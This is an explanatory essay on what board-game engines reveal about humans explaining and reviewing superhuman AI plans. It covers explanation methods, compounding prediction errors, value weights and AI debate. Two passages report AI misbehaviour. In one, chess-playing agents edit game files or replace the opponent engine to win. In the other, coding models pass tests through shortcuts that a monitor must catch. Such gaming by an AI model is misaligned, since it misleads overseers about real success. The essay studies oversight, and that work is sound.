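# What board games can and cannot show about explaining superhuman AI plans

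## How game engines are explained, and the argument from games to plans

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. In 1997 the chess engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a Go professional of the highest rank. Engines have improved a great deal since then and now give better advice than any human could, but often no human can explain it. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, quote the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that people can still disagree with an engine, but "we have lost the ability to explain why".

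The same difficulty arises whenever an AI system is better at a decision than the person who must approve it. The system proposes a plan, a series of actions in the real world, and a reviewer must approve, reject or question it even though they could not have produced it. Board games are the best-studied version of this situation, so people often cite chess and Go when they argue about whether humans could supervise such systems. But board games have some features that the real world mostly lacks, and how far the comparison holds depends on those features.

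### How an engine picks a move

Engines depend on every part of the definition of a game in *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022). Two players move tokens on a finite board. The rules fix the starting state, each player's legal moves in every state, and which states end the game in a win, a loss or a draw. Both players see everything, and each move leads to exactly one new state, which both know in advance.

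An engine can therefore look ahead without guessing what its moves will do. It lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, building a branching structure called the search tree. In chess the tree soon grows too large to search completely. White has 20 legal moves at the start, and players usually have more later. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10^43 possible positions. So the engine stops at some point and gives each position it has reached a number, the evaluation, which estimates how good the position is for one side. The traditional unit is the pawn, or the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn.

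Then the engine works backwards, assuming that White always takes the branch with the highest number and Black the branch with the lowest. Programmers call this minimax. The engine chooses the move that leads to the best number for the player whose turn it is, and the main line is the sequence of best moves for both sides that leads to that number.

An old opening trap shows the parts at work. Black's bishop, on the edge of the board, attacks a white knight, and behind the knight on the same diagonal stands White's queen. If the knight moves away, the bishop can take the queen (chess players call this a pin). White is considering moving the knight anyway, to capture a pawn in the centre. (In notation: 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bc4 d6 4 Nc3 Bg4 5 h3 Bh5, and now 6 Nxe5.)

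Suppose the engine evaluates a position just by counting pieces: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 9 for a queen. A search of two half-moves finds White's knight taking a pawn and Black's bishop taking White's queen, for a total of −8, so the knight move looks terrible. Searching three half-moves further shows that taking the queen loses the game, because White's bishop gives check, Black's king has only one square to go to, and White's other knight gives checkmate. Minimax therefore has Black capture the first knight instead. White's queen, which now has an open diagonal, takes Black's bishop. Black's knight takes White's bishop, and the queen gives a check that also attacks that knight, then captures it. Each side has lost a bishop and a knight, and Black has also lost a pawn, so the evaluation is +1. This exchange is the main line.

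Modern engines replace the piece count with a neural network, and they search fast and very selectively. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to its developers. Even at that speed, searching every branch would only reach a depth of 8 half-moves, maybe 10, according to the project's FAQ. Stockfish goes far deeper by discarding more than 90% of the moves; at depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per turn. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a search of every branch would have found.

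The evaluation also no longer corresponds to actual pawns. On Stockfish's current scale, +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Cui and colleagues instead use a formula from the chess site Lichess, which converts c centipawns into a winning chance of 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)). This gives about 59% for +1.0 and 50% for an even position. Both conversions produce forecasts, and the Stockfish developers point out that the true chance depends on the opponent and on how much time the players have.

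Chess uses the Elo rating to measure the strength of players, as opposed to positions. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. Stockfish 19, the newest release, gains up to 44 points on version 18, which gives it an expected score of up to about 0.56 against that version.

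Ratings are only meaningful among players who play each other, which makes it hard to compare engines with people. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker player should expect roughly one draw in 160 games. The Stockfish developers therefore consider it almost impossible to rate an engine on the human scale, because a human would have to keep playing it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

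### What an explanation can look like, and what it leaves out

The simplest way to explain an engine's move is to show the main line. In the example, the main line is an orderly exchange of pieces. It leaves out the capture of the queen, because Black does best to avoid it, but that is the one reply anybody looking at the move would ask about. The move works only because capturing the queen leads to checkmate.

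Cui and colleagues have some evidence that written descriptions of a strategy help less when the opponent doesn't always make the expected reply. They gave 30 students puzzles from a chess manual, with and without descriptions of the right strategy, and scored the final positions as chances of winning. When the opponent always made the engine's preferred reply, descriptions by a language model raised the average score from 0.452 to 0.604. When the experimenters instead tried three replies at every turn and continued with the one the student handled worst, the rise was half as large, from 0.437 to 0.513. The manual's own human-written solutions lost less of their benefit in this second test, but scores varied so much between students that the comparison between the two kinds of description is only suggestive. Describing every reply is unrealistic, because with about 35 legal replies to each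 move, three opponent moves already produce 42,875 lines.

The evaluation is still shorter. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, point out that a player can learn from it which move the engine prefers, but not the ideas behind the preference. It also isn't a good guide to which moves need explaining. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) reports that commentary based on changes in evaluation emphasizes shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 that human commentators ignore, and misses sacrifices and quiet winning moves. The trap shows how this method can miss a sacrifice. An engine that has found the knight move already includes the extra pawn in its evaluation before White plays the move, so the number hardly changes when White offers the queen.

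A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by naming what one option brings about and the other does not. For example, White's capture wins a pawn and removes the pin, while a quiet developing move does neither. Epstein observes that strong human players teach in much this way, by showing the dangers of a bad move and the benefits of the alternatives. Chinook, the program that played checkers perfectly, could offer no explanation of a wrong move beyond "there's a better move". A contrast can also identify a real but irrelevant difference. Press and Golubev give the example of "Black has a pawn on d6", which correctly distinguishes the positions after one move from those after another but explains very little about why either side stands better.

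Named concepts, such as "pin" or "sacrifice", are easy to remember and apply across positions, but they don't specify which move to play. Cui and colleagues gave o3, a language model from OpenAI, 100 puzzles with different kinds of help. It scored 0.622 with no help and 0.611 with a list of the relevant concepts, so the concepts did not improve its score. With a pruned version of the engine's search tree, it scored 0.851, while perfect play would score 0.877.

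A prose description that o3 wrote from the tree did nearly as well as the tree itself, bringing the score to 0.813. The description lost some detail, but it is readable to the many people who can't read a search tree. However, prose can sound right regardless of its content. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents a system that gives reasons for its moves, and treats strong play as a precondition for doing so, since an explanation can be no better than the move it defends.

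### Faithful explanations and useful ones

All of these forms can help a player without being faithful, that is, without giving the actual basis of the engine's choice. Epstein suggests that Deep Blue could have explained one of its moves by listing the 8,000 weights and features in its evaluation function. That explanation would have been about as faithful as possible, but useless. The story of the pin and the checkmate, by contrast, teaches a student why White's move is good, and it would do so equally well if the engine's network contained nothing that corresponds to a pin.

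Researchers use "faithful" in different senses, which makes their results easy to misread. For Cui and colleagues, a description is faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it, which tests whether it captures what the engine does, not why. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well chess ideas carry over to new continuations, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Whether an explanation matches that reasoning hardly matters to a chess student, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the system that made the choice.

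Research on faithfulness is also scarce, even in chess, which may be the best-studied case of people facing superhuman decisions. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) maps recent research that uses chess to study strategic thinking in people and machines. It covers 84 studies from 2023 to 2026, after merging different versions of the same work. Of these, 63 dealt with choosing a move, 43 with assessing a position and 17 with longer-term planning. Only nine dealt with explanation. Six tested whether explanations were correct or useful, and five tested whether stated reasoning matched the process that had produced the decision. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because no second person independently classified all the studies and the map omits work before 2023. But even if a fair number of papers were misclassified, there would still be far more studies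 of choosing moves than of explaining them.

### From moves to plans

A chess student wants to play better, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to authorise actions whose consequences they cannot foresee. Suppose an AI system proposes several hundred changes to how a region runs its electricity grid over the winter. It can supply the equivalent of a main line (what it expects to happen) and an evaluation (how confident it is). The reviewer will also want to know about the replies that the main line leaves out, such as what happens if demand jumps, a supplier fails, or the system has misunderstood what the region wanted.

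It is also not obvious that the reviewer should overrule the system on points of detail. Ciancarini and Pareschi define the synergy of a human and an AI as P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the performance of the pair minus that of whichever member does better alone. When the AI is much stronger, a human who interferes with individual decisions is more likely to make them worse than better, so the synergy can easily be negative. They add that people can still be valuable in setting objectives, handling exceptions and governing the system. Much of the case for having a reviewer rests on this kind of work, but chess games involve little of it.

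People nevertheless argue from games to plans, and they reach different conclusions. The hopeful argument is that games prove humans can learn from superhuman systems. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying concepts that researchers had extracted from the engine AlphaZero. Ciancarini and Pareschi read it as evidence that such knowledge transfers. It is hard to dispute as proof that such learning is possible, but it leaves open whether a reviewer could learn enough, in time, to judge one particular proposal.

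Others argue that if experts can't follow an engine's choices in chess, where the position hides nothing and the rules never change, they should expect to do worse with plans for the real world. The argument's weak point is its assumption that games are easier in every respect that matters. Epstein gives some reasons to think the real world is harder: a board game offers a finite list of moves, while real problems can offer infinitely many choices, and facing an unknowable Go opponent is very different from submitting to an unknowable surgeon.

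The most modest argument is that games give researchers an inexpensive way to test methods of reviewing a stronger system's advice and count how often those methods fail. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes building chess advisers for this purpose, some of them designed to make the player lose. Press and Golubev have a related hope that their own method could explain why one long run of an AI agent succeeds and a similar one fails, when the runs have too many steps for anyone to check by hand.

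Each of these arguments depends on three conditions that board games satisfy and most plans do not. Pleiss and colleagues cite two of them, clear rules and results that an engine can verify, as reasons for using chess in their experiments. First, the rules are fixed, so everyone knows what each move does and no new kind of move will appear partway through. Second, the players, the engine and any onlooker agree on the objective, which in chess is checkmate. Third, a claim about a position is easy to check by play-out, which means continuing the game from there with strong play by both sides and seeing what happens. For example, anyone who doubts White's knight move can take the queen and see that checkmate follows two moves later.

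## Fixed rules and an agreed objective

In the position from the opening trap, White has 37 legal moves, and anyone who knows the rules will come up with the same list. So if a student asks why White doesn't castle instead of taking the pawn, the engine can castle, search Black's replies and compare the result with that of the capture. It can do the same for the other 35 moves, which covers every alternative White had.

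The rules also fix the result of each of these moves, and of every reply Black can make, so "why not castle?" has a right answer that follows from the rules alone. The engine may get it wrong, since it can't search to the end of the game, but longer searches generally bring it closer to the right answer.

In chess, a contrastive explanation can be extended from comparing a move with one alternative to comparing it with every other legal move. For the plan to run a region's electricity grid over the winter, it covers only the alternatives somebody thought of, because nobody has a list of everything one could do about a region's electricity. If the reviewer asks why the plan doesn't pay large factories to shut down on cold evenings, perhaps the AI system considered this and rejected it, or perhaps the idea never came up. A reviewer who asks about three alternatives and gets three good answers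 has learned about those three and not much about a fourth. Each answer is also a forecast, usually made by the system that wrote the plan. The answer about factories, for example, depends on how many would accept, at what price, and whether they would really switch off.

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) draws much the same distinction. It calls problems of social policy "wicked" and the problems that science had learned to handle "tame". Tame problems can still be hard. One of the paper's examples is a chess problem in which the player has to force checkmate in five moves. A finite set of rules covers every situation the player can meet, and the player knows when the problem is solved. No such rules define the permissible ways to reduce street crime, and people who work on problems like that tend to stop because they have run out of time or money.

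Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and fluid, and that AI systems would not need new kinds of concepts or techniques to work on the ill-structured ones. The claim about techniques is debatable, but Simon was right that machines could work on such problems, as AI agents now do routinely. However, a reviewer, unlike a planner, needs some assurance that nobody has overlooked a much better or safer option. A system can be very good at coming up with options without being able to give that assurance.

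Parts of a plan can have rules and an objective nearly as fixed as those of chess, which helps the reviewer. If each of 40 power stations needs one week of maintenance within a 20-week period, the number of possible timetables is finite, and a program may be able to show that none is cheaper than the proposed one under the stated assumptions. The reviewer can then concentrate on checking those assumptions.

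### Twenty predictions in a row

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the AI system predicts the result of each step correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 predictions are right is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. It drops below one half at the 14th step. To give the whole plan a 0.95 chance, the system would have to be right about each step with probability 0.9974. In chess the corresponding number is 1, because the rules determine what each move does to the board, and 1^20 is still 1. (This leaves the opponent's choices open, of course. It means only that a given sequence of 20 moves always leads to the same position.)

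The difference also affects explanations. A chess teacher can justify a move by something that happens 20 moves later, such as a pawn reaching the far end of the board and becoming a queen, if the opponent has no better defence. When the first step of a plan makes sense only because of the 20th, its justification depends on everything in between going as predicted.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, calls this kind of exponential decline the textbook picture. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied it to how often agents complete tasks. If a task consists of many equal, necessary subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, then an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The same arithmetic applies when the failures are wrong predictions rather than failed subtasks.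 The half-life in the example above is about 13.5 steps.

The figure of 0.36 assumes that the errors are independent. If they can be related in any way, the chance that all 20 predictions are right can be anything from 0 to 0.95, even though each still has a 0.95 chance of being right. It is 0.95 if every prediction rests on the same assumption, for example that the winter will be no colder than usual, so that they are all right or all wrong together. It is 0 if exactly one prediction fails every time, with each of the 20 equally likely to be the one that fails (1/20 = 0.05). Neither extreme is realistic, but a reviewer who is told only that each step is 95% likely to be right can't tell where in this range the plan lies.

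Steps in real plans often share assumptions. This makes it more likely that every step succeeds, but it also means that when something goes wrong, many steps fail together, possibly including the backups.

The simple formula also fails when plans differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all plans are easy, with an accuracy of 0.99 per step, and half are hard, with 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but about 48% of the plans get through 20 steps without an error, rather than the 36% the formula gives. The error rate also falls, from 5% at the first step to 3.4% at the eleventh among plans that have had no errors so far, because most of the hard plans have already failed and not because any plan has become safer.

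This makes it hard to find out how failure works in AI agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, publishes data on their success at tasks of different lengths. Later analyses of such data seemed to show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, so Ord gave up the constant rate. Zhao (2026) objected in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't support this conclusion. Even perfectly measured curves of the kinds these analyses fitted can't rule out a risk that rises within each task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve.

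Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others of the same length, then much of the variation is between tasks. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in METR's first data release suggest that the risk of failure rises within tasks, but they depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Human time may also be only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent. So it remains unclear whether an agent is more likely to fail at its 15th step than at its fifth.

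Some errors cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three benchmarks for cases in which the agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes or built on them. It estimates that these cases made up 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). The estimates are rough, since which steps are correct is partly a matter of opinion. The first error already rules out a flawless run, so the errors it causes don't make one less likely, but they may quickly add to the number of wrong steps in a plan.

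A plan can still succeed if a prediction behind it is wrong. Political scientists debated a similar point decades ago, over a model by Pressman and Wildavsky that multiplied the chances of approval at each stage of a government programme. The product was so low that the success of any federal programme seemed paradoxical. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) concluded that this result depended on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case.

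Multiplying the step probabilities leaves out second attempts. If somebody notices each failure and can retry the step once, with the same 0.95 chance of success, then each step succeeds with probability 0.9975 and all 20 succeed with probability 0.95, compared with 0.36 without retries. A reviewer might therefore do better to ask how anyone would notice that step 7 had failed than to argue about whether its probability of success is 0.95 or 0.97.

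### Small worlds

The calculation so far assumes that somebody has written down the right 20 steps and the right possible results. Leonard Savage, a statistician whose work underlies much of modern decision theory, examined when people can do this. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten. Three acts and two states of the world give a table of six consequences, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs.

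The table can represent a good deal of ignorance. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage splits the two states into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. To include later decisions, he divides "break into bowl" into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A plan in this sense includes a response to everything that might happen, so it contains much more than a main line.

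Savage called this the "look before you leap" principle. He noted that, taken to the extreme, people following it would have to choose one fully detailed policy today for the rest of their lives. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People can apply the principle only within a small world, a simplified situation with a manageable set of states and acts.

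Chess may seem an odd companion to the picnic here, since a game counts as a small world "almost by definition", as Binmore (2017) says in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son Sam takes the picnic-and-chess remark to mean that the theory was only for small worlds, but chess and picnics are hard for different reasons. The rules of chess determine every entry in its table, which is far too large for anyone to write out. For a picnic, someone first has to decide what belongs in the table. Rain certainly does, but wasps, a closed road, or a guest who can't eat nuts might too.

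Chess engines handle the game's size well enough to beat every human player. More computing power helps less with the picnic, because it can't guarantee that the table includes every row it needs. Binmore makes a similar point about the credit crunch of 2007–2008. Experts would doubtless have done better if they had tried harder, but they could never have worked out the implications of every possible event in a large world beforehand. When an event nobody has examined happens, Binmore thinks people should be free to reconsider their beliefs from scratch, not just update them by a formula they chose earlier. This gives reviewers a reason to prefer approving a plan in stages, so that they can reconsider it when something unforeseen happens.

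Savage could not give rules for choosing a small world, and believed that the choice might always be a matter of judgment and experience. In another example, Jones has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible, or keep the money. Each option is a gamble in the larger world, even if the small world describes it as a certain outcome. The convertible is worth buying despite its fragility only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, illness in the family would make either car a mistake, and inflation would make either car better than cash.

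Steps in plans have the same problem. "A second supplier is under contract by November" looks like a result, and the system may predict it correctly, but the contract helps only if the supplier delivers during a cold spell, when everyone else wants its gas too. So even the 0.95 in the earlier calculation may be too high, since a step can count as correctly predicted without achieving what the plan needs from it.

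An AI system that writes a plan also chooses the limited set of facts and assumptions under which the plan makes sense. A reviewer who checks the steps one by one accepts that choice, perhaps without noticing. Asking what the plan leaves out seems a better use of the reviewer's time, and it may require much less skill than the system has. For example, someone who lives in the region might know that a hospital there has an unreliable generator.

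### A chess game on a computer

Chess is a small world only if the player can do nothing except make legal moves. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language-model agents to win against a powerful chess engine and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. Some agents concluded that they couldn't win by playing, and then altered the game's files, replaced their opponent with a weaker engine, or had a second copy of the engine choose their moves.

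OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o3 made such attempts in 36% and 88% of runs, respectively, while o1 and o3-mini made none. With o3, leaving the word "powerful" out of the instructions made the behaviour less common but did not stop it. The experiment used a single task and models that are now old, so the rates are not a guide to current agents. But it does establish that an agent can act outside a game when it has the means. The list of legal moves was a complete description of chess, but the agents could also do anything else a user could do on that computer.

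Stockfish can't cheat in this way when it plays normally, because all it can do is name a move. Similarly limiting an AI agent to a fixed list of actions is a good precaution, but the list doesn't determine the results of those actions. If the list includes "Send an email to the supplier", the result still depends on what the email says and how the supplier responds.

The agents that altered the files had also literally followed their instruction, which was to win. Bondarenko and colleagues recorded wins by o3 through tampering but none through ordinary play. Anyone who looked only at the final result would have counted the tampering as success.

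### Beyond "because it wins"

An explanation of a chess move can stop at checkmate, as it does in the opening trap, because a student who asks why checkmate is good is no longer asking about chess. But someone reviewing a plan that reduces costs can sensibly go on to ask whether it should reduce them, and at whose expense.

Suppose two plans for the grid are scored out of ten on low cost and on few power cuts. Plan A scores 9 for low cost and 4 for few power cuts, and plan B scores 5 and 8. To compare them, the reviewer multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, then adds up the results for each plan.

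| Weight on cost / on power cuts | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 5.5 | 7.1 |

Plan A scores higher if cost gets more than half of the weight, and plan B scores higher if cost gets less. Even if both plans would do exactly what the AI system predicts, two reviewers who agree on every fact could choose differently because they weight cost differently. A better forecast would not help them, and a faithful explanation of how the system reached its recommendation would help only by revealing which weights it had used.

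The scores also contain a value judgment, because somebody had to decide how many hours without power separate a 4 from an 8. If a stricter scorer gives the same two plans 2 and 9 for power cuts, plan B wins by 7 to 5.5 at equal weights, and plan A now wins only if cost gets more than about 64% of the weight. A reviewer who sees only the totals would not know that the result depended on how the power cuts were scored.

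Decision theory gives limited help with choosing the weights. Savage used it mainly to check decisions for consistency. Someone who prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A has made a mistake, and will probably want to revise one of the three preferences once somebody points this out, but the theory doesn't determine which one. An AI system could usefully check a reviewer's stated priorities in this way and still have no basis for saying what they should be.

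When a plan affects many people, the weights aren't the reviewer's alone to choose. Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. People with electric heating and no savings may care about both columns more than anyone else. A reviewer needs some kind of authority to settle the matter on their behalf, such as a mandate from an elected council, and skill at judging plans doesn't provide it.

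Chess players also want different things, although they agree on what counts as a win. With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is worth 1 (a win), 0.5 (a draw) or 0 (a loss) to a player. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* points out that two positions worth 0.5 can be very different for people. One may be a "dead draw", so simple that a grandmaster would never go wrong, while the other may require the opponent to find a series of difficult moves to survive. This difference comes from what people find hard rather than from the rules of chess. Steering towards the second kind of position is one of the most important skills of top players.

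Suppose the simple position always ends in a draw, while the complicated one ends in a win for each side a quarter of the time and in a draw otherwise. Both positions have a value of 0.5 with perfect play and an expected score of 0.5 in practice. A player who needs only a draw to win the tournament should choose the simple position, because the complicated one leads to a loss a quarter of the time, but a player who must win should choose the complicated one. An engine evaluation that rates the positions as equal, with an explanation that they are equal, doesn't help either player choose between them.

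The disagreement is still mild compared with disagreements in public policy. Each player can state their purpose in a sentence ("a draw is enough"), nobody disputes whether a game was drawn, and the purpose doesn't change when the player sees the result.

### When the goal seems clear enough

Many real tasks look more like board games than like disputes over public policy. A delivery firm wants its vans to cover the same addresses using less fuel. A programmer wants a program to stop crashing. If a reviewer can write a test that settles whether the task has succeeded, the goal seems clear enough, and a great deal of useful work is of this kind.

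Software is a good place to examine the objection because programmers routinely write tests that computers can run automatically. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that any such test is only a stand-in for what people want. People leave part of their intention unstated, and often can't state it until they see a result that meets the description but is still wrong. Such results are hard to predict. For example, a test that only checks whether a program crashes will accept a program that does nothing.

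The Qwen team built training tasks from real changes to software projects. Each task has a written request and a set of tests that must fail on the old version of the software and pass on the version with the real fix. Some requests were a few words long with no usable context, or referred to private discussions that the AI agent couldn't read. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the request, or demanded an exact copy of the original programmer's spelling mistake, so an agent could do what the request described and still fail. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites other recent studies that found tests of this kind passing incorrect solutions and failing correct ones.

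The team also built an automated judge to find the bad tasks and compared its results with human labels. They scored each version of the judge from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines false alarms with misses. The versions scored 91 to 95 at recognising whether a request was clear, but only 75 to 81 at recognising whether the tests matched the request.

Training makes the gap matter more. A model rewarded for passing tests learns to pass them by any available means, and a more capable model finds more of them. Some agents looked up the original fix online instead of working it out. The Qwen team trained one version of a model with a monitor that penalised such shortcuts and one without, then tested both on three sets of software tasks. Without the monitor, an average of 28.57% of attempts passed the tests through a shortcut and 40.22% passed without one. With the monitor, the averages were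 0.56% and 60.53%.

These figures add up to a test pass rate of about 69% for the model without the monitor and about 61% for the model with it. Someone who went by the tests alone would have wrongly picked the model without the monitor, although the other solved one and a half times as many tasks legitimately. The monitor is imperfect, and the team had to keep adding patterns to it as the model found new shortcuts. The same monitoring defined what counted as a shortcut in the results, so any shortcuts it doesn't recognise would count as legitimate solutions. In mathematics and software, even a computer-checked proof can only establish that a result meets the specification somebody wrote.

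Some of the evidence supports the objection. The same paper analysed senior software engineers' conversations with a coding assistant at work, using a language model to label each user reply as positive, neutral or negative. Of the negative replies, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the request, and 21.1% concerned misunderstandings of it. Most complaints were therefore about work that failed by a standard both sides could probably have agreed on, and a good test should catch many such failures. But these users were experts asking for code in their own field, and they could correct the assistant in the next message. A reviewer who approves a winter's worth of changes to a power grid will often know less about power grids than these engineers knew about software, and may not find out until January that the system misunderstood the request.

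## Testing a claim by playing the position out

A chess student who doubts an engine's move can test it immediately by playing the position out. In the opening trap, Black has 36 legal replies after White's knight captures the pawn, and the student can try any of them and see how the engine answers. Taking White's queen leads to checkmate. If Black takes the knight with a pawn instead, White's queen takes the bishop, which leaves White a pawn ahead and threatening checkmate.

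A strong player can stop there. A beginner who isn't convinced that a pawn matters can propose Black's next move, see the engine's reply, and continue until the board shows something they can judge for themselves, if necessary a checkmate 40 moves later. The beginner needs to know the rules but not to understand any of the engine's moves. Playing the position out is so effective that anyone testing whether people can judge chess advice by argument alone has to prevent them from doing it, which is hard in a conversation.

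### One line out of many

A play-out that White wins shows that White can beat the replies Black chose. To prove that White wins whatever Black does, the engine would need a full strategy, with an answer to every possible reply at every turn. If White makes ten moves and Black has 35 possible replies to each, the strategy has 35^10 end positions, or about 2.8 × 10^15. Checking one per second would take about 87 million years.

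A single challenge takes only 20 moves, ten by each side. The engine only has to answer the replies the student tries, so it doesn't have to write out its whole strategy and the student doesn't have to read it. Questioning can therefore replace a proof that nobody could read, provided that somebody asks the right questions.

Playing a position out with random replies can easily miss a refutation. Suppose exactly one of Black's 35 replies refutes White's move. A student who tries ten different replies at random has a 29% chance of finding it. If the refutation takes three precise moves in a row, each from 35 options, a random line finds it on average once in 42,875 attempts, and a thousand random lines would probably miss it. A play-out therefore needs strong play by both sides. The student can have a second engine choose Black's moves. If White still wins, that is evidence that the untried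 replies were no better, since a strong opponent would probably have chosen a better one.

If White loses the play-out, that isn't conclusive either. The loss shows a weakness in the strategy the engine used, but White may have had a better move somewhere along the way. In chess, the student can go back and try that move without losing anything, whereas a failed attempt at a real plan may take a whole winter.

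### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar check for AI systems in general. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The paper compares this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by the engine AlphaZero is good, but another copy of AlphaZero can propose a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and at the end of the game the novice can count the score.

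In an example that uses words instead of moves, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows one line through the possible arguments instead of listing every advantage of both places. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the arguments they left out. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

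The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A problem is in the class P if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly, even if finding one is very slow, as with large sudoku puzzles. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, no matter how long it takes. Finding perfect play in a game of limited length is in PSPACE. A computer that worked through every line of 20 chess moves would need far longer than the age of the universe, but it would only have to store the line it was on.

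Suppose the judge is a simple program that can only solve problems in P. If Alice makes one statement and Bob says nothing, the judge can settle problems in NP, because Alice can state the solution for the judge to check. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says. Every further exchange adds another "whatever Bob says". A win in chess has the same structure, because White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until checkmate. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the length of the question, debate with perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

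Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Alice's two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds the dispute is over a single number. If Alice has counted 999,999 as prime, for example, the judge only has to see that it is divisible by 3. If Alice had given the right total and the right counts, Bob would have had no wrong count to point to.

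Bob has the harder task because he must know which half is wrong. This is easy for numbers below a million and hopeless for numbers with a hundred digits. The original theory assumed that the honest debater could do this kind of work, however long it took. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the number of steps the honest side needs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's length, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

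In less formal debates, the honest side can still fail to show that its opponent is wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes earlier work on "obfuscated arguments", in which the debater who is wrong presents a long, complicated argument that the other can't rebut briefly. A chess player who knows a move is bad can usually show it by playing the refutation, but someone who knows a 300-page grid plan is bad may be unable to find the mistake.

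### The last step

In all these examples, the debate ends with something the judge can settle alone: a score, a passport service, a number divisible by 3. Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge identified 48.2% of the digits from random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images.

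The liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels was only 74.4%. A reviewer can apply the same rule fairly easily by having an AI system write down its forecasts before the questions start. It is harder to reproduce the experiment's other advantage, which is that the debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. The paper notes that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

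Suppose two systems debate whether the backup gas supplier in the grid plan is reliable. The reviewer can check whether the contract gives other customers priority. If the dispute then depends on whether the supplier's storage will be full in late January, the debate has usefully identified the right question, but more debating can't settle it because there is nothing to look up yet.

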